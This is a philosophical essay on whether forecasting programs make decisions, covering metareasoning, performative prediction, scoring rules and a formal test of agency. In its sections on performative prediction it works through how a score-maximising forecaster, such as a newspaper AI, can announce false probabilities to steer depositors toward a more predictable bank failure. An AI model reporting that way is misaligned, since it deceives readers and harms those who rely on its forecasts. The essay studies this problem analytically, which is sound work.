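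Huw Price disagrees about how much of causation the trees could discover. He and Peter Menzies have compared causation to colour, which we explain partly by how things look to observers like us. In *Foreign Perspectives on the Causal Realm*, Price argues that causal concepts depend on the viewpoint of a deliberating agent, so creatures in a different situation could apply them differently. In *The Practical Arrow*, he takes up Dummett's trees as a challenge to this view, since they suggest that causal thinking might not need agency.

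Suppose a tree can see a barometer through the window of a hut. It has watched the needle drop on 100 days, and rain followed on 80 of them. On ten of those 100 days, the needle dropped only because a bird flew in and knocked it. Rain followed on just two of those ten, about as often as it rains on a random day. The tree can work out that moving the needle doesn't bring rain. In the notation used earlier, it has estimated P(rain | needle drops) at 0.8 and P(rain | do(needle drops)) at 0.2 without touching the needle. It only had to assume that when birds knock the needle doesn't depend on the weather.

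Dummett could count this as the observers' concept of cause. Price could answer that the tree learned something about causes only by treating the bird's knock as if it were an action, which means borrowing an agent's point of view. Either way, the tree knows something about what would follow from an intervention, and it could use that knowledge if it became able to act. Observers seem to have the idea of making a difference but no way to make one themselves.

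Dummett imagines his trees communicating with one another, however, so they aren't completely cut off. One tree's warning can change what its neighbours expect, which makes the trees more like oracles than sealed predictors. A Weather Watcher can't influence others even in this way. But it might notice that dwelling on last year's flood spoils its mood for the morning, and stop for that reason. It would then have, within its own mind, both an action and a cause to learn from.

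### Deciding what to believe

The most obvious inner decision for a predictor would be deciding what to believe. People do speak of deciding that a price is fair, or that it will probably rain. But deciding *that* it will rain usually means reaching a conclusion from the evidence, whereas deciding *to* take an umbrella means choosing between options. The disputed question is whether anyone can choose a belief the way they choose to take an umbrella.

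Williams's essay "Deciding to Believe", reprinted in *Problems of the Self*, argues that the nature of belief makes it impossible to acquire beliefs at will. If I could acquire beliefs at will, as I can raise my arm, I would know that I could acquire a belief whether or not it was true. But to believe something is to take it to be true. If I knowingly used this power, I would have to take a claim to be true while knowing that I had adopted it without regard to its truth. Williams thought that I couldn't seriously regard such a state as one of my beliefs.

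The argument that no one can believe at will has a gap. Even if I can't hold a belief while I remember choosing it, I might be able to once I have forgotten. I might also acquire a belief at will and then find evidence that supports it. And someone might be able to believe at will only when the evidence is almost evenly balanced, in which case she wouldn't be ignoring the truth when she did so.

William Alston defended a more modest claim, that people are psychologically unable to believe at will, whether or not the idea is contradictory. For example, someone offered a large reward for believing that the United States is still a British colony couldn't simply decide to believe it. Both philosophers can accept that people influence their beliefs indirectly, by choosing their company or what they read. But that doesn't make belief voluntary, just as blushing isn't voluntary even though people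 can bring it on by thinking of something embarrassing.

Williams's and Alston's arguments lead to different conclusions about machines. A programmer could write a forecasting program that sometimes changes its stored probability of rain from 0.7 to 0.01 and deletes the record of the change. Alston's claim is about human psychology, so it gives no reason to think a machine couldn't work this way. On Williams's view, the program can't knowingly give itself a belief like this, although his argument has the same gap for a deleted record as for human forgetting. For a functionalist, the new number has much of the role of a belief if the program goes on to use it in its flood calculations.

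The rain program from the earlier examples does nothing like this. It gets a 0.7 probability of rain from a barometer reading, which is much closer to deciding that it will rain than to deciding to believe that it will. Self-fulfilling beliefs aside, it is hard to find a choice in that step.

### Judging and attending

Strawson (2003), in *Mental ballistics*, argued that very little of our thinking is action, which challenges the idea that reaching a conclusion is itself something we do. On his view, judgements, new ideas and even decisions come to us, and we don't control what they will be. We can only set our minds to a topic and prompt them when they wander. If you multiply 17 by 24 in your head, you can choose to start and bring your attention back when it drifts, but you don't choose the answer, 408.

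This seems right about 408, but it doesn't follow that the multiplying wasn't an action. Controlling the exact content of a thought in advance would require already having had the thought, so no one could meet that standard. It would also rule out ordinary physical actions. A cricketer who takes a catch meant to catch the ball, not to make those exact finger movements, and nobody concludes that the catch just happened to her. Strawson also relied on what thinking feels like to him, and a critic can ask whether his theory has influenced that feeling.

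Alfred Mele gives the example of trying to think of seven animals whose names begin with "g". You can't choose to have "goat" come to mind, since you would already have to think of it to choose it. But you can keep searching, reject "jaguar", remember the names you have and stop at seven. Christopher Peacocke goes further than this example requires and counts judging itself as a mental action, alongside calculating and attending.

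The dispute about judging matters less for a predictor than it may seem, because Strawson and his opponents agree that a thinker can choose which question to take up and can keep working on it. If a sealed system makes inner decisions, it most likely makes them in directing its own work.

### Choosing what to compute

Computer scientists have a theory of how to choose what to think about. Thinking takes time, and not all of it is worth the time. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, it evaluated about 200 million positions a second. Kasparov evaluated about three, but he nearly kept up because he was much better at choosing which positions to think about.

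Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated computations as actions that bring gains and losses. The value of a computation is the improvement you should expect from running it, minus the loss it causes. As Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, summarises their chapter, there is no point in computing if the delay does more harm than the result does good, or if the result can't make a difference. Eric Horvitz and colleagues applied a similar idea to probabilities in *Reflection and action under scarce resources*, defining the expected value of computation in terms of how likely a system is to arrive at various probabilities if it keeps computing.

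Suppose a sealed program puts the chance of rain at 0.5. It can run a pressure model that will move the forecast to either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability. If the program stops now, its expected squared error, or Brier loss, is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it runs the model, its expected loss will be 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, whichever way the forecast moves. Running the model therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16, and the program should run it if the penalty for doing so, measured in the same units, is less than 0.16.

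The two possible forecasts have to average 0.5, the present forecast. If running the model were expected to raise the forecast on average, the forecast should already be higher. So the value of a computation, ignoring the resources it uses, is the variance of the forecast it will produce, which is the average squared distance from the present forecast. Here both possible forecasts are 0.4 away from 0.5, so the value is 0.4² = 0.16.

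The program may have several calculations to choose from, as in this constructed example:

| Calculation | Forecast afterwards | Value before cost | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the pressure model | 0.9 or 0.1, equally likely | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Recheck the humidity | 0.6 or 0.4, equally likely | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Look for a storm front | 1 or 0, with probability 0.1 each; otherwise still 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

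If it has time for only one, it should run the pressure model.

The reader with the umbrella takes it whenever the chance of rain is above 0.2. Rechecking the humidity doesn't help her, because she would take it at either 0.6 or 0.4. The pressure model is useful to her because it might lower the forecast to 0.1, and then she would leave the umbrella at home. A calculation is useful to someone who has to act only if it could change what she does, whereas a system graded on accuracy gains something from any calculation that could move its forecast.

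A program that evaluates one calculation at a time can stop too early. Suppose rain depends on whether two readings agree. Working out either reading alone leaves the forecast at 0.5, so each calculation has zero value on its own, and the program stops. Working out both would have moved the forecast to 0.9 or 0.1. The program has to plan ahead to find this, but planning also takes computation, and so does working out whether to plan. At some point the program has to follow a rule without first calculating whether the rule is worth following. Horvitz and colleagues discuss doing some of this analysis beforehand, by studying how earlier problems went.

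### Does choosing a calculation count as deciding?

Yudkowsky argued that a question-answerer needs goals to decide how to think, and choosing what to compute was part of what he meant. This choice is the strongest candidate for an inner decision. The program in the table meets the four conditions suggested earlier: it has several calculations it could run, works out a difference between them, ranks them by that difference and runs the top one. If somebody raised the penalty for running the pressure model to 0.15, the program would look for a storm front instead, given the same evidence about the weather.

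A sealed program can still make this choice. Its possible reports tied because none of them affected anything it valued, but its possible calculations don't tie, because running the pressure model changes its later forecast. That change is an ordinary physical effect even though it stays inside the machine, so even causal decision theory can recommend one calculation over another.

People often make decisions that concern only their own thinking. A woman doing a crossword in her head who gives up on one clue to try another has made a decision, even if she never writes down an answer or mentions it to anyone. Someone could still object that a program managing its own arithmetic isn't deciding, because a decision must concern something outside the machine, but the woman's decision concerns nothing outside her head.

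A harder objection is that a system whose only goal is accuracy has nothing left to decide, because the numbers determine the right calculation just as the evidence determines the right forecast. I don't think that works even for this simple program. To set the values in the table, somebody had to decide how much accuracy a second of computing is worth, which weather data can't determine.

When the program has two questions to answer, its accuracy is no longer a single quantity, even if taking more time has no downside. Suppose it has one minute left and can use it to cut the expected loss of either its rain forecast by 0.16 or its flood forecast by 0.05. If the two forecasts matter equally, it should work on the rain forecast. If the flood forecast matters four times as much, improving it is worth 0.20, so the program should work on that instead.

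Many programs never make this comparison. A program that always runs the same thousand steps has no choice about what to compute. One that stops when its last two estimates differ by less than 0.01 is more like a thermostat, because its running time varies but it doesn't work out what another step would gain. The engineers who picked the 0.01 may well have considered that gain, and if so, they made the decision.

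A program that chooses its calculations has some control over its final beliefs, even if it can't believe at will. Suppose its target is a rain forecast of at least 0.8, and it starts at 0.5. One available calculation would settle whether it will rain, moving the forecast to 1 or 0 with equal probability, so the program would reach its target half the time. Another, requiring the same amount of computation, would move the forecast to 0.8 with probability 0.625 and to 0 with probability 0.375. If the program runs the second calculation and stops, it reaches its target 62.5% of the time. No series of calculations could do better, because the possible forecasts must average 0.5 and none can fall below 0. Its expected loss is 0.625 × 0.16 = 0.10, whereas the first calculation would have reduced it to zero. Every forecast the program returns is correct given the calculations it has run, but a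 program that chose calculations only for accuracy would have run the first one.

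## Is a prediction a decision when it changes what it predicts?

A sealed program can influence its own final forecast but not the weather. Once people read a forecast and react to it, the forecast may also change the probability of the event it predicts. Machine-learning researchers call a forecast that does this a performative prediction.

Interest in predictions that change what they predict is much older than machine learning. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, find the idea in the logician John Venn, who noted in 1866 that publishing general observations about human conduct may influence that conduct. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. In 1968, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson described an experiment in which they had told teachers at an elementary school that a test had identified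 pupils who were about to make remarkable progress. In fact, they had picked these pupils, about a fifth of the school, at random. Eight months later, the pupils' IQ scores had risen significantly more than their classmates' had, although a later review of such studies warned against overstating the effect.

### The reaction function

Suppose a program announces a probability p that a bank will fail this month. The reaction function f(p) is the probability that the bank fails once its depositors have read p. For a rain forecast, the reaction function is flat, because if the chance of rain is 0.7, it stays at 0.7 whatever the program announces. For a bank with nervous depositors, f(p) rises with p.

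An announcement is a fixed point if f(p) = p, which means that it is still correct after people have reacted to it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use this as their standard of honesty. A forecaster is honest if the number she announces matches what she believes after taking the announcement into account. They give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run, with the reaction function

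f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so all three are fixed points. Announcing 0.5 would make the probability of a run 0.476, so 0.5 would be slightly too high.

Some social scientists held that no public prediction of human affairs could be correct, because people would react to it and make it false. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) describes two replies from 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on market prices and one by Herbert Simon on election polls. Both used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, from topology, to prove that a correct public prediction exists if the outcome changes continuously with the prediction and stays within limits.

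For a single probability, you can see why by graphing f alongside the diagonal line on which f(p) would equal p. Since f(0) can't be less than 0, the graph of f starts on or above the diagonal, and since f(1) can't be more than 1, the graph ends on or below the diagonal. If the graph has no jumps, it has to meet the diagonal somewhere.

If it does jump, there may be no honest answer. Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, imagine that Alice is up for promotion and her insecure boss can tell how confident she is. He is certain to promote her if she puts her chance of promotion below 0.5, and certain not to otherwise, so any probability she settles on is wrong. The Brier loss, the squared error used earlier, still ranks her possible reports. The best is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25, although she then has no chance of promotion.

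The proofs from 1954 also don't show which number a forecaster should announce. Palacio-Vera points out that to find it, the forecaster would have to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe her. His model has "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers avoiding a road they expect to be jammed are hermits. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public prediction can be possible even when a correct private one isn't.

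### Two honest answers

In a constructed example, a bank's depositors stay calm if the announced probability of failure is below 0.3, and the bank then fails with probability 0.1. At 0.3 or above, enough of them withdraw their money to raise the probability to 0.5. The reaction function jumps at 0.3 but still has two fixed points, 0.1 and 0.5, and either would be an honest forecast.

Their expected Brier losses are different. When a program announces p and the true probability becomes f(p), the expected loss is

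f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (p − f(p))².

As before, the expected loss has a term for the uncertainty of the event and a penalty for the gap between the report and the truth. The penalty is zero for an honest forecast, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for announcing 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for announcing 0.5. The program would score better by announcing 0.1, even though 0.5 would be equally correct.

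This is good for the bank only because of these particular numbers. Suppose frightened depositors would make the bank fail with probability 0.95. Announcing 0.95 would then be honest, and its expected loss of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 would be lower than that of announcing 0.1. Expected Brier loss is lower when the outcome is more predictable, and a bank that is almost certain to collapse is more predictable than one that will probably survive.

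Checking the forecasts against what happened wouldn't reveal the problem. If the program announced 0.5 for 100 banks like the one in the original example, about 50 would fail and its record would look perfect. But about 40 of those 50 would have survived if it had announced 0.1. King and Mertens argue that self-fulfilling prophecies are especially troublesome because they come true, so neither people nor machines get an error signal and nobody corrects the mistake. They cite predictive policing, in which a program forecasts high crime in an area and the police send extra patrols there, so they record more crime than they otherwise would have.

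### One honest answer and a better score for a false one

A program whose score depends on its effects can also score better by giving a false answer. Suppose a different bank has the reaction function f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. The only fixed point is 0.4, and announcing it has an expected loss of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. With this reaction function, the expected loss of announcing p simplifies to 0.2 + 0.1p. The program therefore gets its lowest expected loss, 0.20, by announcing 0, even though the probability is then 0.2.

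| Announced probability | True probability afterwards | Uncertainty term | Penalty for the gap | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

When the program announces 0 instead of 0.4, it incurs a penalty of 0.04 for being wrong but calms depositors enough to reduce the uncertainty term by 0.08. The bank then fails with probability 0.2, though a depositor who took the forecast literally would think it couldn't fail.

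The score-maximising report is the number with the best expected score once its effect on the outcome is counted. It can differ from the fixed point even when there is only one, so having several honest answers is not the only source of the problem.

The problem extends beyond these numbers. If the program starts at the honest report of 0.4 and lowers its announcement by 0.01, the true probability falls by 0.005, which reduces the uncertainty term by about 0.001. The gap between report and truth is now 0.005, but the penalty is the square of that gap, only 0.000025. A small lie adds almost no squared-error penalty, while the improvement in predictability is roughly proportional to the size of the lie. The honest report can therefore have the best Brier score only in special cases, such as a flat reaction function, a fixed point of exactly 0.5 (where a small change in probability hardly affects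 the uncertainty), or a fixed point at 0 or 1.

The effect is worse with the newspaper's bank-run forecast. The honest announcements of 0.1 and 0.9 each have an expected loss of 0.09, and the honest announcement of 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.24. The AI gets the best score, an expected loss of 0.054, by announcing that a run is certain. The true probability of a run then becomes 0.946, which is higher than it would be after any of the three honest announcements.

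### How large can the gap be?

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no scoring rule solves the problem in general. For any strictly proper scoring rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function whose only fixed point is that probability, but under which a different report gets a better expected score.

Their proof starts with a world in which the true probability always equals the announced one, so f(p) = p. Every report is then honest, but a strictly proper score gives some of them a higher expected score than others. They then weaken the reaction slightly, so that only one report remains honest. Expected scores change very little, so a report that scored clearly better than the honest one still does. For example, f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p has its only fixed point at 0.5, where the expected Brier loss is 0.25. Announcing 1 makes the true probability 0.95 and reduces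 the expected loss to 0.05.

They also prove that such cases are typical. Under fairly mild conditions, if a smooth reaction function is drawn at random, there is zero probability that any report strictly between 0 and 1 is both honest and score-maximising.

The gap has limits, though. With two possible outcomes and a Brier score, a score-maximising report strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − 0.5),

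where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function, or how much the true probability changes when the announcement changes slightly. If the slope is positive, the program exaggerates, announcing a number further from 0.5 than the truth. A program with little influence exaggerates very little, as these results for straight-line reaction functions with a fixed point of 0.4 show:

| Slope of the reaction function | Score-maximising report | True probability afterwards | Gap |
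|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.388 | 0.399 | 0.011 |
| 0.3 | 0.325 | 0.378 | 0.053 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

Oesterheld and colleagues' general bound for this case, expressed as a difference between probabilities, is half the steepest slope. They found that the bound is tight for slopes up to 0.5. Beyond that, the largest gap between the announced probability and the resulting one shrinks, because announcing a probability increasingly makes it true. That isn't very reassuring, since the report can still be far from the fixed point. In the example with a slope of 0.9, the program announces 1 and is wrong by only 0.05, but the honest answer was the fixed point, 0.5.

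For events with two outcomes, engineers who know a limit on the slope can choose a scoring rule that makes the gap as small as they like. Let G(p) be the expected score for announcing p when p is the true probability. The general version of the equation replaces p − 0.5 with G′(p)/G″(p), G's first derivative divided by its second. If G(p) = e^(Kp), this ratio is 1/K everywhere. With K = 100 and a slope of 0.5, the program's report would be wrong by 0.005.

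The tuned rules achieve this accuracy by penalising errors unevenly. With K = 100, the same small error is penalised about 17 million times as heavily when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. A program trained on such a score might learn to be accurate near two thirds and inaccurate near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule with a similar guarantee has a similar imbalance. The tuned rules also rank the fixed points, so a program that maximised its score would favour either the highest or the lowest of them. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small for every reaction function of a given steepness.

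To see how large the errors might be, they generated 1,000 random reaction functions for events with five outcomes and found the report with the best Brier score for each. In the 948 runs that finished, the average distance between the report and the true probabilities, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences, was 0.100. These were toy models, not measurements of how real people react. All the results also concern the report that would score best, and they don't show that a program searches for it. A program that doesn't account for its effect on depositors could keep announcing 0.4.

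### Emily and the summerhouse

Philosophers came to the same problem from the theory of knowledge. Some hold that accuracy is the basic good for beliefs, and use decision theory to work out which rules of reasoning best achieve it. In 2013, Hilary Greaves objected that this approach recommends plainly irrational beliefs. Her best-known case, which Konek and Levinstein discuss at length, is called Imps.

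Emily is walking through a garden, and a child is playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. Each of the ten will come out with probability 1 − 0.5x, where x is her degree of belief that there is a child in front of her. If she believes what she sees (x = 1), each comes out with probability 0.5. If she manages to be certain that there is no child in front of her (x = 0), all ten come out.

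Her total loss is the sum of her squared errors over all eleven children. If she believes in the visible child, she gets that one right, but the best probability she can give for each of the other ten coming out is 0.5, which loses 0.25 per child, or 2.5 in total. If she denies the visible child, she loses 1 for that child and nothing for the others, because she can be certain that they will come out. If her degree of belief in the visible child is x, the total is 1 + 3x − 1.5x², which is lowest when she denies the child (x = 0).

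With only three children in the summerhouse, believing her eyes would lose 0.75, and denial would no longer score better. Different measures of accuracy can also give different results for the ten children, but Konek and Levinstein accept that for any such measure, someone could construct a case in which taking the "epistemic bribe" improves overall accuracy.

In another of Greaves's cases, Bob is about to try to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence. The reaction function is f(p) = p, so any degree of confidence is correct once he has it. But his expected loss is p(1 − p), which is lowest if he is certain of success or certain of failure. If Bob cared only about accuracy, he would have no reason to prefer the certainty that gets him across to the one that makes him fail.

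### Fitting the world or shaping it

Konek and Levinstein reply that the objection confuses having a belief with the act of forming it. They borrow an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective writes down butter when he bought margarine, the mistake is in her record. A belief is like the detective's record because it is meant to fit the world.

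On their view, we should judge an act by what it causes and a belief by how well it fits the facts. If Emily cared only about accuracy, denying that the child is there would be the better act. But because the child is standing there, she could see that her belief was less accurate than another. They conclude that holding it would be irrational, since a rational believer doesn't prefer another set of beliefs to her own.

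They compare two ways of making sure your partner likes her birthday present. You could find out what she wants and buy it, or buy her socks and give her a pill that makes her want socks. The pill might produce a better match, but it isn't what people mean by choosing a good present.

Judging beliefs by how well they fit the world requires treating the world as fixed while comparing them, which would be absurd for most actions. If you treated whether you will eat well tonight as already settled, you would never turn on the oven, because gas costs money whether you eat well or not. Konek and Levinstein think we should compare beliefs this way, though not actions like cooking.

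Their rule gives sensible answers for the two constructed banks. With fixed points at 0.1 and 0.5, either belief is acceptable, and the lower loss at 0.1 is no reason to adopt it. With the fixed point at 0.4, only 0.4 is acceptable. A forecaster who believed 0 would know that the chance was 0.2, and so would regard 0.2 as more accurate than her own belief. The rule also has drawbacks, since it allows Bob any degree of confidence, and Alice, facing her contrary boss, would be irrational whatever she believed. Konek and Levinstein accept this because they think the world sometimes makes it impossible to be rational.

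It is less clear that their distinction applies to a machine. The children in the garden react to what Emily believes, whereas depositors react to what a program announces. A person can believe 0.2 and say 0, and saying it is clearly an act. If a program calculates 0.2 but displays 0 because 0 scores better, we should judge the display as an act too. But many programs have no belief separate from the number they output. The output is then the closest thing they have to a belief, and it makes sense to ask only whether it fits.

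Konek and Levinstein also point out that someone who picks whatever leads to the most accuracy is making a practical choice, just as she would be if she cared most about "apple pie". Building a particle collider or reading your sister's diary might also make your beliefs more accurate. This undermines the idea that an AI is safe because accuracy is its only goal. If it selects its outputs for the accuracy they will produce, it is choosing between actions, and it can score well by influencing what depositors do.

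### Settling on a number without choosing it

When there are two honest answers, one could argue that giving either must be a decision. Suppose the head of a central bank knows that whether she predicts calm or trouble, her statement will bring it about. Either prediction would be honest, but she plainly decides something by making one, because the evidence leaves the outcome open and her choice determines it. Rubi and Johannes's stock-market oracle, which could correctly predict either a rise or a fall, seems to be in the same position.

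The comparison assumes that the program arrives at its number the way she arrives at her statement. Oesterheld and colleagues describe procedures that work differently. The program holds the outcome probabilities fixed and finds the report that scores best against them, rather than searching for the report that would score best once people had reacted. It then updates the probabilities to reflect people's reaction to that report and repeats both steps. Because the scoring rule is strictly proper, each new report is the latest true probability.

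With the bank whose only fixed point is 0.4, a program starting at 0 would go to 0.2, then 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375, approaching 0.4. With the newspaper's bank-run forecast, the result depends on the starting value. From 0.5, the reports fall to 0.476 and 0.446 and eventually approach 0.1. From 0.7, they rise to 0.718 and 0.738 and eventually approach 0.9. The program doesn't compare the two end points. It approaches one of them because of where somebody started it.

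The program doesn't need a model of depositors. Suppose it forecasts failures for thousands of similar small banks, which new owners reopen each month, and always announces the previous month's failure rate. If each bank reacts as in the 0.4 example, the announcements will approach 0.4 in the same way, apart from chance variation. A clerk with a spreadsheet could do this without knowing that anyone read the forecasts. But the announcements don't always settle. If the reaction function were f(p) = 1 − p, a program that started at 0.3 would alternate between 0.3 and 0.7 forever.

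Prediction markets, in which people bet on events and the prices serve as forecasts, can settle in a similar way. Oesterheld and colleagues show in a model that if each trader has little weight, the market's forecast will be near a fixed point. A small trader can hardly move the forecast, so she gains little by trying to change the event through it. The forecast may still influence the event a great deal, but no trader chose it to have that influence.

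The four conditions for a decision suggested earlier distinguish a program that searches from one that settles. Both have several possible outputs. The searching program calculates the expected score of each announcement, including its effect on depositors, ranks the announcements and returns the best one, so it meets all four conditions. The settling program does not rank its possible end points, so it fails the conditions that require a system to evaluate its possible outputs and select one on that basis. If both programs announced the same number, the effect on the bank would be the same.

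Changing the scoring rule would show the difference between a program that searches for the best score and one that settles. If the honest answers are 0.1 and 0.5, the searching program announces 0.1 under the Brier score. With the same evidence and depositors, it would announce 0.5 if its engineers switched to the exponential rule, which is also strictly proper but gives more points to honest reports of higher probabilities. A settling program that started at 0.2 would end at 0.1 under either rule, and would end at 0.5 only if someone moved its starting point to 0.3 or higher.

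People who think any such output is a decision could reply, correctly, that somebody has to set the starting point. An engineer who set it at 0.2 to protect the bank would have made a decision about the bank. If she copied the number from last month's report without thinking about depositors, nobody chose the outcome, although we might blame her for not considering it. We can't blame the program in the same way if it has no means of comparing the outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a settling system could be safer, because its predictions are honest and it doesn't optimise its choice of fixed point for any goal. The depositors would still be much worse off at 0.5 than at 0.1, which is a reason to prefer designs that don't select one fixed point, such as those that return every fixed point or predict what would happen if nobody read the answer.

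A forecast isn't a decision just because it can change the event or because several honest answers exist. An honest answer is weak evidence about how a program works, since 0.1 could come from either a search or a settling process. A case with only one honest answer, or fixed point, is more informative. At the bank where f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, a settling program approaches 0.4, but a program searching for the best Brier score announces 0. A broken program might also announce 0, so an investigator would need to change the depositors and try again. If they became slightly more nervous, so that f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the fixed point would move to 0.6 and the expected loss would become 0.3 − 0.1p. The settling program would then approach 0.6, the broken one would stay at 0, and the searching program would jump from 0 to 1. Experiments would be needed to find out whether trained models ever behave like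 the searching program.

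## Is the choosing done by the trained predictor or by its training?

An investigator could make a bank's depositors more nervous to see how a forecasting program responds. She could leave the trained program unchanged or retrain it among the more nervous depositors. Many programs would keep printing the same forecast if left unchanged but would learn a new one if retrained.

This difference matters a great deal for the formal definition of agency in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022), which defines an agent as something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm would probably change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

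### The mouse on the ice

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it meant to with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.30.

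An ordinary causal graph of the mouse example has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. A mechanised causal graph gives each of these three variables a second node, its mechanism, which sets how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the position is the chance of slipping, and the mechanism for the cheese is where the cheese tends to be. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule.

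Experimenters find the arrows between mechanisms by changing one and seeing whether another responds. If they move the cheese to the left on 90% of trials, the mouse's rule changes from "go right" to "go left". The same happens if they make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. Either change has to last for many trials so that the mouse can discover it and adapt.

To test whether the choice is a decision, the experimenters also remove the choice's effects, for instance by putting the mouse in a random square whatever it chooses. If moving the cheese then no longer changes the mouse's rule, the mouse had been adapting because of what its choice led to, and Kenton and colleagues' procedure labels the choice a decision. A similar test shows that the mouse's position matters to it only as a means to the cheese, because the mouse would stop adapting to the ice if its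 position made no difference to whether it got the cheese.

A thermostat fails this test because it would keep switching on the heater in a cold room even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about reinforcement learning, in which a training procedure adjusts a program, called a policy, to earn more reward. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the trained policy, because it is frozen and won't adapt.

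### The same test on a predictor

The same test applies to the rain program, with its report, the outcome and its score as the three variables. The report and the outcome both affect the score, but the report doesn't affect the outcome.

Suppose investigators switch the score from squared error to absolute error. The finished program still returns 0.7, so its report isn't a decision. If they retrain it under the new score, it learns to return 1 on the same barometer reading, because that report minimizes expected absolute error. If they then give every report the same score, changing the formula no longer affects what the program learns. For the program together with its training, the report is therefore a decision aimed at the score, even though no report affects the weather.

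Even if a predictor can't affect the outcome, its training is still an agent on this definition. The training adapts to how reports are scored, which is what people mean by fitting a program to data, but it doesn't favour dry days over wet ones. Kenton and colleagues get a similar result for a thermometer, which doesn't warm or cool anything. If people measured temperature on another scale, the designer would have drawn a different blueprint, so the blueprint is a decision aimed at correct readings.

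With the bank, the report also affects the outcome. The earlier bank with the reaction function 0.2 + 0.5p has only one fixed point, 0.4. If the depositors become more nervous and the function changes to 0.3 + 0.5p, a frozen program that prints 0.4 will still print 0.4. Retraining could change its output to the new fixed point, 0.6.

A change in the program's predictions after retraining is not enough to show that it is steering the depositors. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this kind of adaptation can reveal goal-directed influence. They say that a system that recommends content, and adapts to changes in how its recommendations alter people's opinions, can be interpreted as influencing people in a goal-directed way. But retraining the rain program in a wetter climate would also change its numbers, and that program has no influence on the rain. Training that moves a prediction from 0.4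 to 0.6 may likewise only be following the correct answer.

The investigators have to look at how the prediction changes to tell steering from predicting. A process searching for the best squared-error score would jump from 0 to 1 when the depositors became more nervous, and both predictions would be wrong. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure labels every decision correctly, but the proof assumes that each agent maximises its utility. Training that settles on 0.4 when 0 would score better violates that assumption.

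A predictor can also be part of a system that acts on its surroundings. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a "critic" predicts how much reward each action would bring, and an "actor" takes the action with the highest predicted reward. The critic is scored on its squared error, as a forecaster is. Kenton and colleagues label the critic's predictions and the actor's actions as decisions with different utilities. They warn that someone who modelled only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system wasn't trying to influence its surroundings.

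Freezing a program also doesn't guarantee that it fails the test. People pass without retraining because they change what they do when told that their actions have new consequences. A program could do this too, if it took a description of the depositors as an input and calculated the expected score of every possible announcement. It would switch from 0 to 1 when given a description of more nervous depositors, without any change to its code. Kenton and colleagues' conclusion about frozen policies holds only "in general", and a program like this is an exception.

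### What counts as the policy?

The test requires investigators to know in advance which part of a system is its policy. For a forecasting program, the policy could be the numbers stored in it during training, those numbers together with its latest input, or the rule for changing the numbers during training. An investigator who picks the stored numbers will usually find that they don't adapt, while one who picks the results of the training rule will usually find that they do. A sceptic could say that the test's result only reflects the investigator's assumptions.

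Kenton and colleagues accept part of this. In their thermometer example, the blueprint is the decision if the graph includes it. If the graph leaves it out, the thermometer becomes the decision, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. They find both descriptions reasonable. They also require a clear way to measure and change every variable, including the mechanisms, which is demanding for a large neural network.

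Repeating a task partly separates ordinary variables, which vary from one round to the next, from mechanisms, which carry over and change only through learning. Kenton and colleagues show how to build a mechanised graph from such a sequence, using the example of an algorithm that repeatedly picks an option, receives a reward and adjusts its rule. For a program that trains on daily forecasts, today's forecast is an ordinary variable and the stored settings that produce it are the mechanism. The division is harder to draw for a system that can change its whole approach halfway through a round, as a person might after hearing some news.

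The choice of policy doesn't make the test arbitrary, however. An experiment could test whether this program would change its report, or whether retraining would change it. These are different questions, and it is a mistake to draw conclusions about one from the answer to the other.

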